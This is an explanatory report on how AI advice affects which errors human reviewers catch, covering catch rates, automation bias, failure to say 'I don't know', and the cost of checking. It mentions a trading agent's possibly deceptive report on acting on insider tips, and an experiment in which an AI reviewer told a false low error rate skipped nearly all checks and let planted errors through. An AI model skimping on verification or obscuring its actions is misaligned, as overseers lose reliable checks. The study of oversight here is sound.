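# How AI advice changes which errors human decision-makers still catch

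## What does it mean to catch an AI's error, and how is it measured?

In many fields, an AI system now advises on a case and a person who has seen the advice makes the final decision. A recruiter sees which applicants a program ranks highest, a loan officer sees an estimated risk of default, and a radiologist sees a region that software has marked on a scan. Judges and child protection workers receive risk scores. People who check AI-written text or code are in a similar position, except that the advice is the whole piece of work. The person making the decision is the reviewer, who can accept the AI's output or overrule it.

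Organisations keep a human reviewer partly because the law can require one. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* notes that the EU's AI Act mandates human oversight for high-risk uses. Organisations also expect the reviewer to notice the AI's errors. Studies most often report the share of all decisions that are correct, but this is a poor test of that expectation because advice usually changes how many errors people make and also which ones. People avoid some errors they would have made alone, but they approve some of the AI's.

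### Three conditions

A full experiment measures performance on the same kind of case in three conditions: the human without the AI's advice, the AI alone, and the human with the advice. Whether the combination looks better or worse can depend on which of the other two it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, which is 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, with the same design, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. This is complementarity, a joint decision more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than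 the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, but the study did not test this.

The fake-review pattern is the more common one. Across 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers, with small human audits. They found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects they measured come with an AI-alone condition, so the rest can show whether the AI helped the person but not whether the person helped the AI.

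### The two-by-two table

Even with all three conditions, an accuracy figure does not show which errors remain. To find out, researchers sort every case by whether the AI was right and whether the final decision was right.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct advice followed | Introduced error |
| **AI wrong** | AI error caught | AI error uncaught |

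Two rates summarise the table, in notation that Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use. The catch rate comes from the bottom row:

q0 = P(human right | AI wrong)

It is the share of the AI's errors on which the person nevertheless decides correctly. The top row gives the accuracy on correct advice:

q1 = P(human right | AI right)

Both rates can also be measured for people who judged the same cases without seeing the advice. The unaided q0 is the share of the AI's errors that people would have avoided by themselves, which makes it the natural baseline for testing whether advice makes people catch fewer of those errors. It will be low if people and the AI fail on the same cases more often than by chance (correlated errors).

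An introduced error is a case in which the AI was right and the final decision was wrong. Error composition means how the remaining errors divide: by source (the AI's or the person's own), by type, and by the group of people they affect. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the final error rate is

(1 − a)(1 − q0) + a(1 − q1)

where the first term is uncaught AI errors and the second is introduced errors. The AI alone errs at the rate 1 − a. Review therefore improves on the AI only when (1 − a)q0 exceeds a(1 − q1), that is, when reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

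Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured all four cells in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, each with an explanation. With the overall verdict alone, 24.2% of all decisions were introduced errors and 14.1% were uncaught AI errors, for a total of 38.3%. With the separate verdicts and explanations added, introduced errors fell to 17.0% and uncaught AI errors rose to 16.1%, for a total of 33.1%. Accuracy improved, but uncaught AI errors rose from 37% to 49% of all errors.

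The catch rate in that experiment fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, but the differences across the four display conditions were not statistically significant. This is partly because the catch rate is based only on cases where the AI is wrong, which made up 240 of the 960 decisions in each condition. A more accurate AI would leave even fewer. Participants in every condition did worse than the AI alone, which was designed to be wrong 25% of the time. They overruled it in 30.5% of decisions, and in about two thirds of those its advice was correct.

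### An invented example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an office replaces one AI adviser with a more accurate one. Adviser A is right in 80% of cases, and its reviewers follow 90% of its correct advice and catch 40% of its errors. Adviser B is right in 90% of cases. Its reviewers trust it more, so they follow 98% of its correct advice and catch only 20% of its errors.

| Per 1,000 cases | Adviser A | Adviser B |
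|---|---|---|
| AI right | 800 | 900 |
| Introduced errors | 80 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 200 | 100 |
| AI errors caught | 80 | 20 |
| AI errors uncaught | 120 | 80 |
| **Total errors after review** | **200** | **98** |
| Share that are the AI's own | 60% | 82% |
| Errors if the AI decided alone | 200 | 100 |

Total errors halve, and a larger share of those that remain are the AI's own mistakes. Review barely reduces errors with either A or B. Reviewers introduce exactly as many errors as they catch with A, and catch only two more than they introduce per thousand cases with B.

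The reviewers of B were right, on average, to defer more than they did with A. At A's rates, they would have caught 40 of B's errors and missed 60, but they would also have introduced 90 of their own. The total of 150 is much worse than the 100 errors B makes alone. By deferring more, they introduced 72 fewer errors but missed 20 more. The best outcome would have combined the higher q1 with the old catch rate, leaving 78 errors.

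A manager who tracks only average accuracy sees a real improvement, from 80% to 90.2%, but can't tell that the catch rate has halved. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how this happens in real data. Across ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time, so correct advice helped more than incorrect advice hurt. The incorrect advice still did harm, but only in a minority of cases, which have little weight in an average over all cases. Average accuracy may be all one needs to know if the AI's errors are no worse than human errors and no more concentrated on particular people, but it is a poor measure of harm if the AI repeats the same mistake on every case of a certain kind.

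### Where the measurements get harder

Rejecting wrong advice guarantees a right answer only when there are two options. With more, a reviewer can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people five-option reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, first without help and then with advice from a language model. They count a participant who ignores wrong advice as having relied correctly, even if the participant's own answer is also wrong. That measure suits a study of trust, but it is not a catch rate. People answered only 36.0% of the questions correctly unaided, and someone who always chose perfectly between their own first answer and the model's would have reached 62.1%. When questions are this hard and have several options, the rate of rejecting wrong advice can be much higher than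 q0.

The table also doesn't show how the person reached the decision. When an AI error goes uncaught, the reviewer may have been right at first and then accepted the AI's wrong answer, or may have been wrong already and the AI agreed. The advice did harm only in the first situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore sets out eight combinations of the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision. In the 22 studies it reviewed, the most common measure was still the accuracy of final decisions (16 studies). Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. None of these measures separates correct advice from wrong advice, so a high rate of agreement could mean that people judged the advice well or that they accepted it without judging it.

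Researchers can record a first decision only if they ask for it before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. Bo and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that paid online participants who see the advice at once have little reason to engage with the problem, which can inflate over-reliance. But a reviewer who has already committed to an answer is in a different position from one who opens a file with the risk score at the top. When participants see the advice immediately, researchers have to get the baseline from a separate unaided group.

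Studies that record first decisions often report the rate at which people keep their own answer against wrong advice, excluding cases where their first answer already matched the AI's. This rate tends to be higher than the catch rate. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 cases in a two-option task. Reviewers start with the same wrong answer on 40 cases and the correct answer on the other 60, and they keep the correct answer on 30 of those 60. The reported rate would be 50%, but the catch rate is 30%, assuming that nobody abandons a wrong answer after the AI confirms it.

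Measuring whether people catch an AI's errors requires knowing when the AI is wrong. In ordinary work nobody may know, because an uncaught error looks the same as correct advice that a reviewer accepted. Experimenters therefore use cases with a settled answer, or insert a mistake (a planted error) and check whether reviewers notice it. Either way, they choose how often the AI is wrong, which was a quarter of the time for the used cars and half the time for the law school questions. Overall accuracy depends on that choice, so it is a poor guide to accuracy in practice. The two conditional rates generalize better, although it is an open question whether people who meet an error in every second case behave like people who meet one in every hundred.

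### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The standard definition, from aviation research by Mosier and colleagues, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It covers acting on wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem that the system did not flag (an omission error). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both forms in older automated systems. It also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias seems to vary by task, interface and accountability.

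*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both forms in one experiment. In it, 120 medical students near the end of their degree prescribed for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine unsafe for that patient. The software gave correct alerts in some scenarios and no alerts in others. In a third set, it gave no alert about the unsafe medicine but warned against a safe one.

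Without alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. They missed it in 8.3% when the alerts were correct and in 77.8% when the software wrongly gave no alert. They left out the safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% when the software warned against it. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. The bias is the rise in each error rate when the software was wrong, which was 28.7 percentage points for the unsafe medicine and 56.9 for the safe one. The 77.8% alone would overstate the bias, since students missed about half of these errors without alerts.

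The average result can also be good despite automation bias. If the software failed in one scenario out of ten and students reacted as they did here, misses would fall from 49.1% to about 15%, but half of the remaining misses would come from the 10% of scenarios where the software failed.

Some reported drops in accuracy are not measured against unaided performance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers were right on 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong; for inexperienced readers the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. For each group, the difference between the two figures is the difference between q1 and q0, which measures how far people follow advice rather than how far their catch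 rate falls relative to unaided reading.

### The bias gap

Unlike the measures so far, the bias gap takes into account whom the errors affect. It is the difference between two demographic groups' true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of qualified (or affected) people whom a decision correctly identifies. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, measured it by showing crowdworkers sets of eight real professional biographies and asking them to pick the four that belonged to a given occupation. They subtracted the rate for men from the rate for women, so a negative gap means that qualified men were identified more often. They calculated the gap for people alone, for the AI models alone and for people with a model's recommendations. They treat the gap and overall performance as separate measures, because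 a system can identify more candidates correctly and still do better for men than for women.

In an invented pool of 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, recruiters with a mediocre adviser pick out 60 of the women and 80 of the men. Their average is 70%, the same as if they had picked 70 of each, and the gap (the women's rate minus the men's) is minus 20 points. With a better adviser they pick out 85 women and 95 men, so the average rises to 90% and the gap shrinks to minus 10 points. The number of qualified people they overlook falls from 60 to 20, but the share of those who are women rises from two thirds (40 of 60) to three quarters (15 of 20).

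## Do people catch fewer AI errors after seeing the AI's advice?

People usually catch fewer AI errors after seeing the AI's advice, although few experiments measure this properly, because few include people who judged the same cases unaided. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues included this comparison. Its students missed unsafe medicines more often when the software wrongly gave no alert than when they worked without alerts. A much larger 2026 comparison, on checking AI outputs, suggests the same effect.

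### A comparison across eight datasets

Shi and colleagues recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Three people rated each item unaided, and three more rated it with each of two kinds of AI assistance.

The items come from eight datasets that resemble the work of overseeing AI systems. In the largest, CulturalBench, raters marked proposed answers to questions about different cultures as true or false. In others, they judged which of two chatbot replies was better, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. The researchers wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. The AI is therefore wrong more often in this study than in many real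 uses.

One kind of assistance, which the researchers call Top-N, gives the rater a short list of possible answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, writes its three highest-ranked candidates and a brief rationale for each. The platform merges duplicates, shuffles the remaining candidates, and hides the ranking and the model's confidence. The rater then chooses a final answer. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the leading candidate was wrong.

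The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, is meant to direct human effort to the parts of a task where the model has low confidence. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, states the goal and splits the task into smaller questions. It answers each question several times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. Where confidence is high, the platform fills in the model's answer, which the rater can edit. The rater answers the remaining questions. The model then either splits the unresolved parts further or combines everything into a final response for the rater to review. The budget did not cover testing both methods with both models, so any difference in results between the methods could also come from differences between Sonnet and Gemini.

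Shi and colleagues scored people using the most common answer among the three raters. They then sorted the items by whether the model behind the assistance had answered them correctly in a separate run.

| Assistance | Items | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| | Model right | about 76% | about 84% |
| | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | Model wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
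| | Model right | about 78% | about 89% |
| | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Accuracy on items the model got right rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks. (The levels in those two rows are derived from other figures in the paper.) Overall accuracy barely changed because these gains roughly offset the losses on items the model got wrong.

Sonnet was wrong on 347 of every 1,000 items. Unaided raters got 127 of those right, and raters who had seen Sonnet's candidates got about 71 right, a loss of 56. On the 653 items that Sonnet got right, raters' mistakes fell from 155 unaided to about 107 with the candidates, a gain of 48. With Gemini's subtasks, the loss was about 52 items per 1,000 and the gain about 73, so overall accuracy rose by two points.

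Shi and colleagues also found the drop when they scored raters individually, so majority voting does not explain it. They gave each dataset equal weight so that CulturalBench, which has almost a third of the items, would not dominate the result. On items the model got wrong, individual accuracy was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks.

### When the right answer was on the screen

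Raters who saw a list of candidate answers often passed over the right one. When Sonnet's leading candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% of the time in the dataset of chatbot replies. Both tasks have just two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. People would have got some of these items wrong without the list, but both rates are also well below the 36.7% that unaided groups achieved across all of Sonnet's errors.

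The platform hid the ranking, so raters could not simply have picked the answer the model ranked highest. They probably found the rationale for the wrong answer more convincing. In one deception item, a trading agent has bought shares after repeated insider tips. Its report to its manager mentions the tips but denies acting on them directly. The reference answer is "not deceptive", because the report discloses the tips' role, and all three unaided raters agreed. The candidate list contained both answers, and the rationale for the wrong one was that the report "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade". All three raters who saw the list called the report deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the unaided raters (50%, 25% and 50%, against 75%, 75% and 50%).

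That reference answer is debatable. Shi and colleagues set aside two other striking examples because their reference answers looked doubtful on a closer reading. The dataset of chatbot replies has a similar weakness. Its reference answers are the preferences of the original users, who had seen an earlier conversation that the raters had not. Some of the "errors" in these datasets are therefore disagreements about a judgement call, and a drop in the catch rate for these is less worrying than a drop for missed tumours.

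The subtask method mostly failed to leave people the hard parts. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had nothing left to do but review the model's answers. In one item from the chatbot dataset, the model had already answered the question "Which option is better overall?" All three raters who saw its answer accepted it, while all three unaided raters had chosen the other reply.

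The subtasks sometimes misled people when the model had the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year differed by specified amounts from those of two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its sub-questions. Each of the three raters relied on a different filled-in fact and named a different wrong director. Showing people a model's partial work can therefore create new errors as well as pass on the model's own.

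The robot tasks come closest to a safety check. Unaided groups missed 10.3% of the detailed plans that were unsafe. This rose to 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans improved.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate Prolific studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that participants were randomly assigned to conditions. The assisted raters may therefore have been different kinds of people from the unaided raters.

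This weakens the main result less than it might seem to. If the assisted groups had just been less able or less careful, they would have done worse on all items. Instead, they did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if the advice pulled their answers towards the model's.

The robot result is less certain. Only 11 people supplied the unaided ratings for that dataset, about 175 each, compared with 21 people who saw candidate answers and 43 who saw subtasks. If those 11 happened to be more inclined than the others to refuse risky-looking tasks, they would catch more unsafe plans and wrongly refuse more safe ones, which is the pattern in the data. The advice may still be the cause, but 11 people are too few to rule out this alternative.

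"Model wrong" also means only that the model answered incorrectly in a separate benchmark run. The advice on a rater's screen came from another run and could differ. On CulturalBench and on a set of factual questions, the benchmark models could search the web and the assistants could not. Candidate answers lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points, and many raters there may have followed bad advice on items that count as "model right". The 20.6% and 21.8% therefore only approximate the catch rate. These mismatches probably make the difference between the two groups of items look smaller, so they are unlikely to have produced it.

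Two data-handling problems also affected the comparison at first. The unaided panel on the factual questions had about seven responses per item instead of three, and larger panels vote more accurately. On CulturalBench, a strict answer format had excluded a quarter of the unaided ratings. The researchers corrected both problems before calculating the results above, and they report them to warn others who use the same design.

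### Doctors who saw wrong suggestions

Some of the best-known demonstrations that wrong advice misleads experts come from medicine, but medical experiments often lack a comparison group that works without AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones.

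Part of that gap may come from ordinary skill, since experienced radiologists would presumably also read the difficult mammograms better without AI suggestions. Correct suggestions can hide this difference by bringing novices up to the same level, so a department that tested its staff only on cases where the AI was right would see almost no reason to prefer experienced readers.

The readers also added little to the suggestions. If each group's accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions holds across the 40 mammograms, the very experienced group would be right on about 71% and the inexperienced group on about 62%, compared with 70% for accepting every suggestion. The experiment had no unaided readings, so it cannot show how much the suggestions lowered the catch rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes more generally that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies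 or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while for the other group the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six.

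Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

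These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, a 14-point difference across all six cases means a difference of about 28 points on the three flawed ones. Many physicians may also never have seen some of the wrong advice, since consulting the AI was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

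However, like the mammography experiment, the trial compares good advice with bad advice and has no unaided group. A physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would probably still score below a colleague who received the right answer, so the trial doesn't show how much of the 14-point difference comes from lacking good advice and how much from being misled by bad advice.

Another way to get a baseline is to ask people for their judgement before they see the AI's advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 94 student and qualified radiographers look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The participants gave an initial judgement, then saw a heatmap of the regions behind the AI's output, and later saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. They could revise their judgement after each. The AI had performed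 well on its laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback improved accuracy in general, but not when the AI was wrong, and not among students when an abnormality was present. Having to answer first may have made the participants harder to mislead.

Evidence from a working clinic looks more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

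The result makes it less likely that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it shows little about whether they caught its errors. When an assessment matches what the physician would have written anyway, the notes don't show whether the physician accepted it. A few accepted mistakes among many routine consultations would also barely change the overall pattern. Finding them would require identifying the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong.

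### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Besides accepting or overruling the AI's advice, a reviewer can often admit that they don't know, and then ask for more information or pass the case on. The two-by-two table omits this option, and most experiments do not allow it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made it their main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

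The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a fairly weak language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong almost every time. They randomly assigned participants to have access to the model's answers or not.

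In the experiment with the largest drop, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In the other four experiments, without payment for accuracy, the rate fell from between 17% and 36% to between 1% and 6%. The drop was just as steep when the advice appeared automatically (35% to 1%) as when people had to ask for it, so a habit of seeking advice cannot fully explain the drop.

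These experiments also nearly measure a catch rate against a randomised baseline, which Shi and colleagues did not have. Because the AI's advice was almost always wrong, people who answered correctly had nearly always avoided an AI error. Across the experiments that did not pay for accuracy, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it.

One of the experiments shows where the extra wrong answers came from. The share of wrong answers is what remains after the other two.

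| Share of questions, no payment for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28% | 11% |
| "I don't know" or equivalent | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points, 17 from a drop in correct answers and 30 from a drop in "I don't know" answers. A study that forced everyone to answer would have missed the larger part of the change. The shift from "I don't know" to wrong answers matters in an office because a case marked "unsure" can go to a colleague, while a confident wrong decision usually goes through without another check.

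In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without payment rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when participants had access to the AI. This differs from the insider-trading example, where raters followed the advice but were less confident than people who received no advice. Those raters could read the message for themselves, while participants answering the film questions had little to weigh against the model's answer.

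Financial incentives helped a little. In three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. When a reminder of these terms appeared with every question, people with optional access to the AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, consulted it for 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and answered 16% correctly instead of 11%. Even at those rates, a participant with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without it.

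The study's design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be at work. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know", so part of the unaided rate may reflect people who made no effort and who could easily fill the box with an AI's answer. The unaided rate was also lowest, at 17%, in the experiment that asked people to rate their confidence, which suggests that the rate depends on how the questions are asked.

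The most important limitation of these experiments is the quality of the AI's advice. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much if the AI were usually right. Some of that decline would then be welcome, because people would be replacing ignorance with correct answers. But reviewers would still need to say "I don't know" in the minority of cases where the advice was wrong, and these experiments cannot show whether they would.

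### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to treating results like these as evidence of a bias towards AI. They argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so a physician who makes an error after reading a mistaken ChatGPT recommendation might have made just as bad an error after a mistaken remark from a colleague.

The objection applies most directly to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Both groups of physicians received recommendations from the same AI, and only the correctness of those recommendations differed. The result shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, and the same is presumably true of advice from a textbook or a senior doctor.

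To test the objection, an experiment would need at least three groups: one given no advice, one given wrong advice attributed to an AI, and one given the same advice, word for word, attributed to a person. None of the experiments described here includes the third group, so the objection remains open. Shi and colleagues and Marcoccia and colleagues compare AI advice with no advice. The radiographers' answers after the AI's feedback can be compared only with their own earlier answers, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment believed that all the suggestions came from an AI.

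Marcoccia and colleagues address this question indirectly. Earlier research found that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion even when averaging the two opinions would be more accurate. The film participants instead gave advice too much weight, abandoning answers they knew or could have worked out.

This is suggestive, but the two situations differ in more than the source of the advice. Averaging only makes sense for someone who already has an opinion, and many of the film participants had none. Someone who has no idea what colour a cartoon turtle was has little reason to discount a friend's answer. A fair comparison would ask the same questions of people who got the wrong answers from a friend.

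Whether a human adviser would have been equally misleading matters little to an organisation that relies on reviewers to catch an AI's mistakes. If reviewers who see the AI's advice answer correctly in 21% of the cases it gets wrong, and would have answered correctly in 37% without it, the extra mistakes affect people either way. The comparison matters more when the AI replaces a human adviser, such as a second reader of mammograms. If wrong opinions from both are equally persuasive, the choice between them depends on how often each is wrong and on which cases.

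The reason people follow wrong AI advice also matters for training. If they trust AI in particular too much, teaching them about its failures should help. If any plausible wrong answer would sway them as much, such teaching may do little unless they also form their own view of the case. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed recommendations. This fits the second explanation, but there was no untrained group to show how much worse they would have done without the training.

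## Does a more accurate AI make people check less?

Comparing advice with no advice does not show what happens when an organisation replaces its AI with a better one. In the invented office with advisers A and B, reviewers trusted the better adviser more and their catch rate halved. A real catch rate could fall for that reason or for at least two others, and an office that wanted to raise it again would need to know which reason applied.

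Checking takes time, and the more accurate the AI is, the less often a check finds an error. Below some error rate, checking is no longer worth the effort, and reviewers who realise this will check less.

Rare errors may also be harder to notice, even for someone who spends just as long checking. A reviewer who has gone through two hundred correct files does not expect a mistake in the next one.

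Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors without checking any less carefully, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, 120 of them easy to spot and 80 hard. Reviewers catch half of the easy errors and a tenth of the hard ones, for a total of 68, or 34%. A better version eliminates 100 of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. Reviewers who catch the same share of each type now catch only 18 of the remaining 100 errors, or 18%.

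Giving one group the old AI and another group the new one can't separate these reasons, because the groups would see different errors, at different frequencies, with different beliefs about the AI. Separating them takes three comparisons:

| What differs between the groups | What stays the same | Reason tested |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy that reviewers believe the AI has | The errors and how often they occur | Checking is not worth its cost |
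| How often errors occur | The planted errors, the stated accuracy and the checking time per case | Rare errors are harder to notice |
| Which AI's typical errors reviewers see | Their frequency and the stated accuracy | The remaining errors are harder |

Experiments that vary how often errors occur need to fix the checking time, because people who see few errors will work out that the AI is good, whatever the instructions say, and may check less for that reason alone. Recording whether a reviewer opened the document or image that exposes the error also helps. If people with the more accurate AI open it less often but catch the error just as often once they do, they miss more errors because they check less. If they open it just as often and still miss more errors, the rarity of errors is the likelier cause.

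Testing rarity is expensive. If one case in 50 contains an error, each reviewer has to judge 1,000 cases to meet 20 errors.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *c* the cost of checking a case, and *L* the loss from an error that escapes. Assume for now that a check always finds the error. A reviewer who doesn't check loses *pL* per case on average, and one who checks pays *c*. Checking therefore pays only when *pL* > *c*, that is, when

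p > c/L

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a short financial brief drafted by an AI. Comparing all nine of its figures with the companies' filings takes 27 minutes, and a wrong figure that reaches the client means ten hours lost, or 600 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contain an error. If 10% do, skipping the check loses an average of 60 minutes per brief, more than the 27 minutes spent checking, but if 2% do, it loses only 12.

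The threshold rises if checks are imperfect. A check that finds only 60% of errors is worth making only if the error rate is above 7.5%. The threshold also depends on whose loss counts. If a wrong figure loses the client ten hours but the reviewer only one awkward hour, the reviewer's private threshold is 27/60, or 45%. A reviewer who considered only that hour would not check an AI that was wrong 40% of the time. In hiring and lending, much of the loss from a wrong rejection likewise falls on the applicant rather than the reviewer.

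Reviewers also have to know *p*, and they have to check briefs to learn it. By Lijo's calculation, a reviewer would have to check about 67 briefs in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%.

Real checking is seldom all or nothing, since a reviewer can skim. Lijo therefore also models checking as a search with diminishing returns, in which an existing error takes five minutes to find on average. Repairing it costs ten minutes, and letting it escape costs 600. The first minute finds an existing error with a probability of about one fifth and then saves 590 minutes, so it pays for itself when *p* exceeds 5/590, about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best policy is to keep checking until only 0.85% of cases still contain an undetected error. The formulas give these results:

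| AI error rate | Best checking time per case | Errors escaping per 1,000 cases | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 8.5 | 97% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 92% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 | 15% |
| 0.5% | none | 5 | 0% |

As the AI improves, the catch rate falls sharply while the number of escaping errors stays the same. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, because in this model a sensible reviewer would produce it too. But the office that bought the better AI gets faster work and no fewer mistakes, until the error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops altogether. The constant number of escaping errors depends on the assumed search curve, and when Lijo tried other curves, it drifted as the AI improved.

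### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo's experiment tested AI reviewers, so it is not direct evidence about people. One version of Anthropic's model Claude checked briefs drafted by another version, and some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up any of the nine figures in a brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of lost time and a missed error as ten hours.

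When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer's checking largely fit the 4.5% threshold. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, the reviewer checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, in all of them. The reviewer almost never checked only some of the figures, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

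One part of the experiment used 40 drafts, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. With the correct error rate in its instructions, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. With a stated rate of 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure, so the catch rate fell from 100% to 25%. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to the errors it missed.

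This experiment comes close to separating the possible reasons for the drop. The drafts were the same in both conditions, so harder errors can't explain it. Whenever the reviewing model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the drop came entirely from not looking rather than from failing to notice. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

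How an AI responds to the prices in its instructions may not show how a tired loan officer would behave. But Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that give some support for the same explanation in people, who weighed the effort of checking against what was at stake.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

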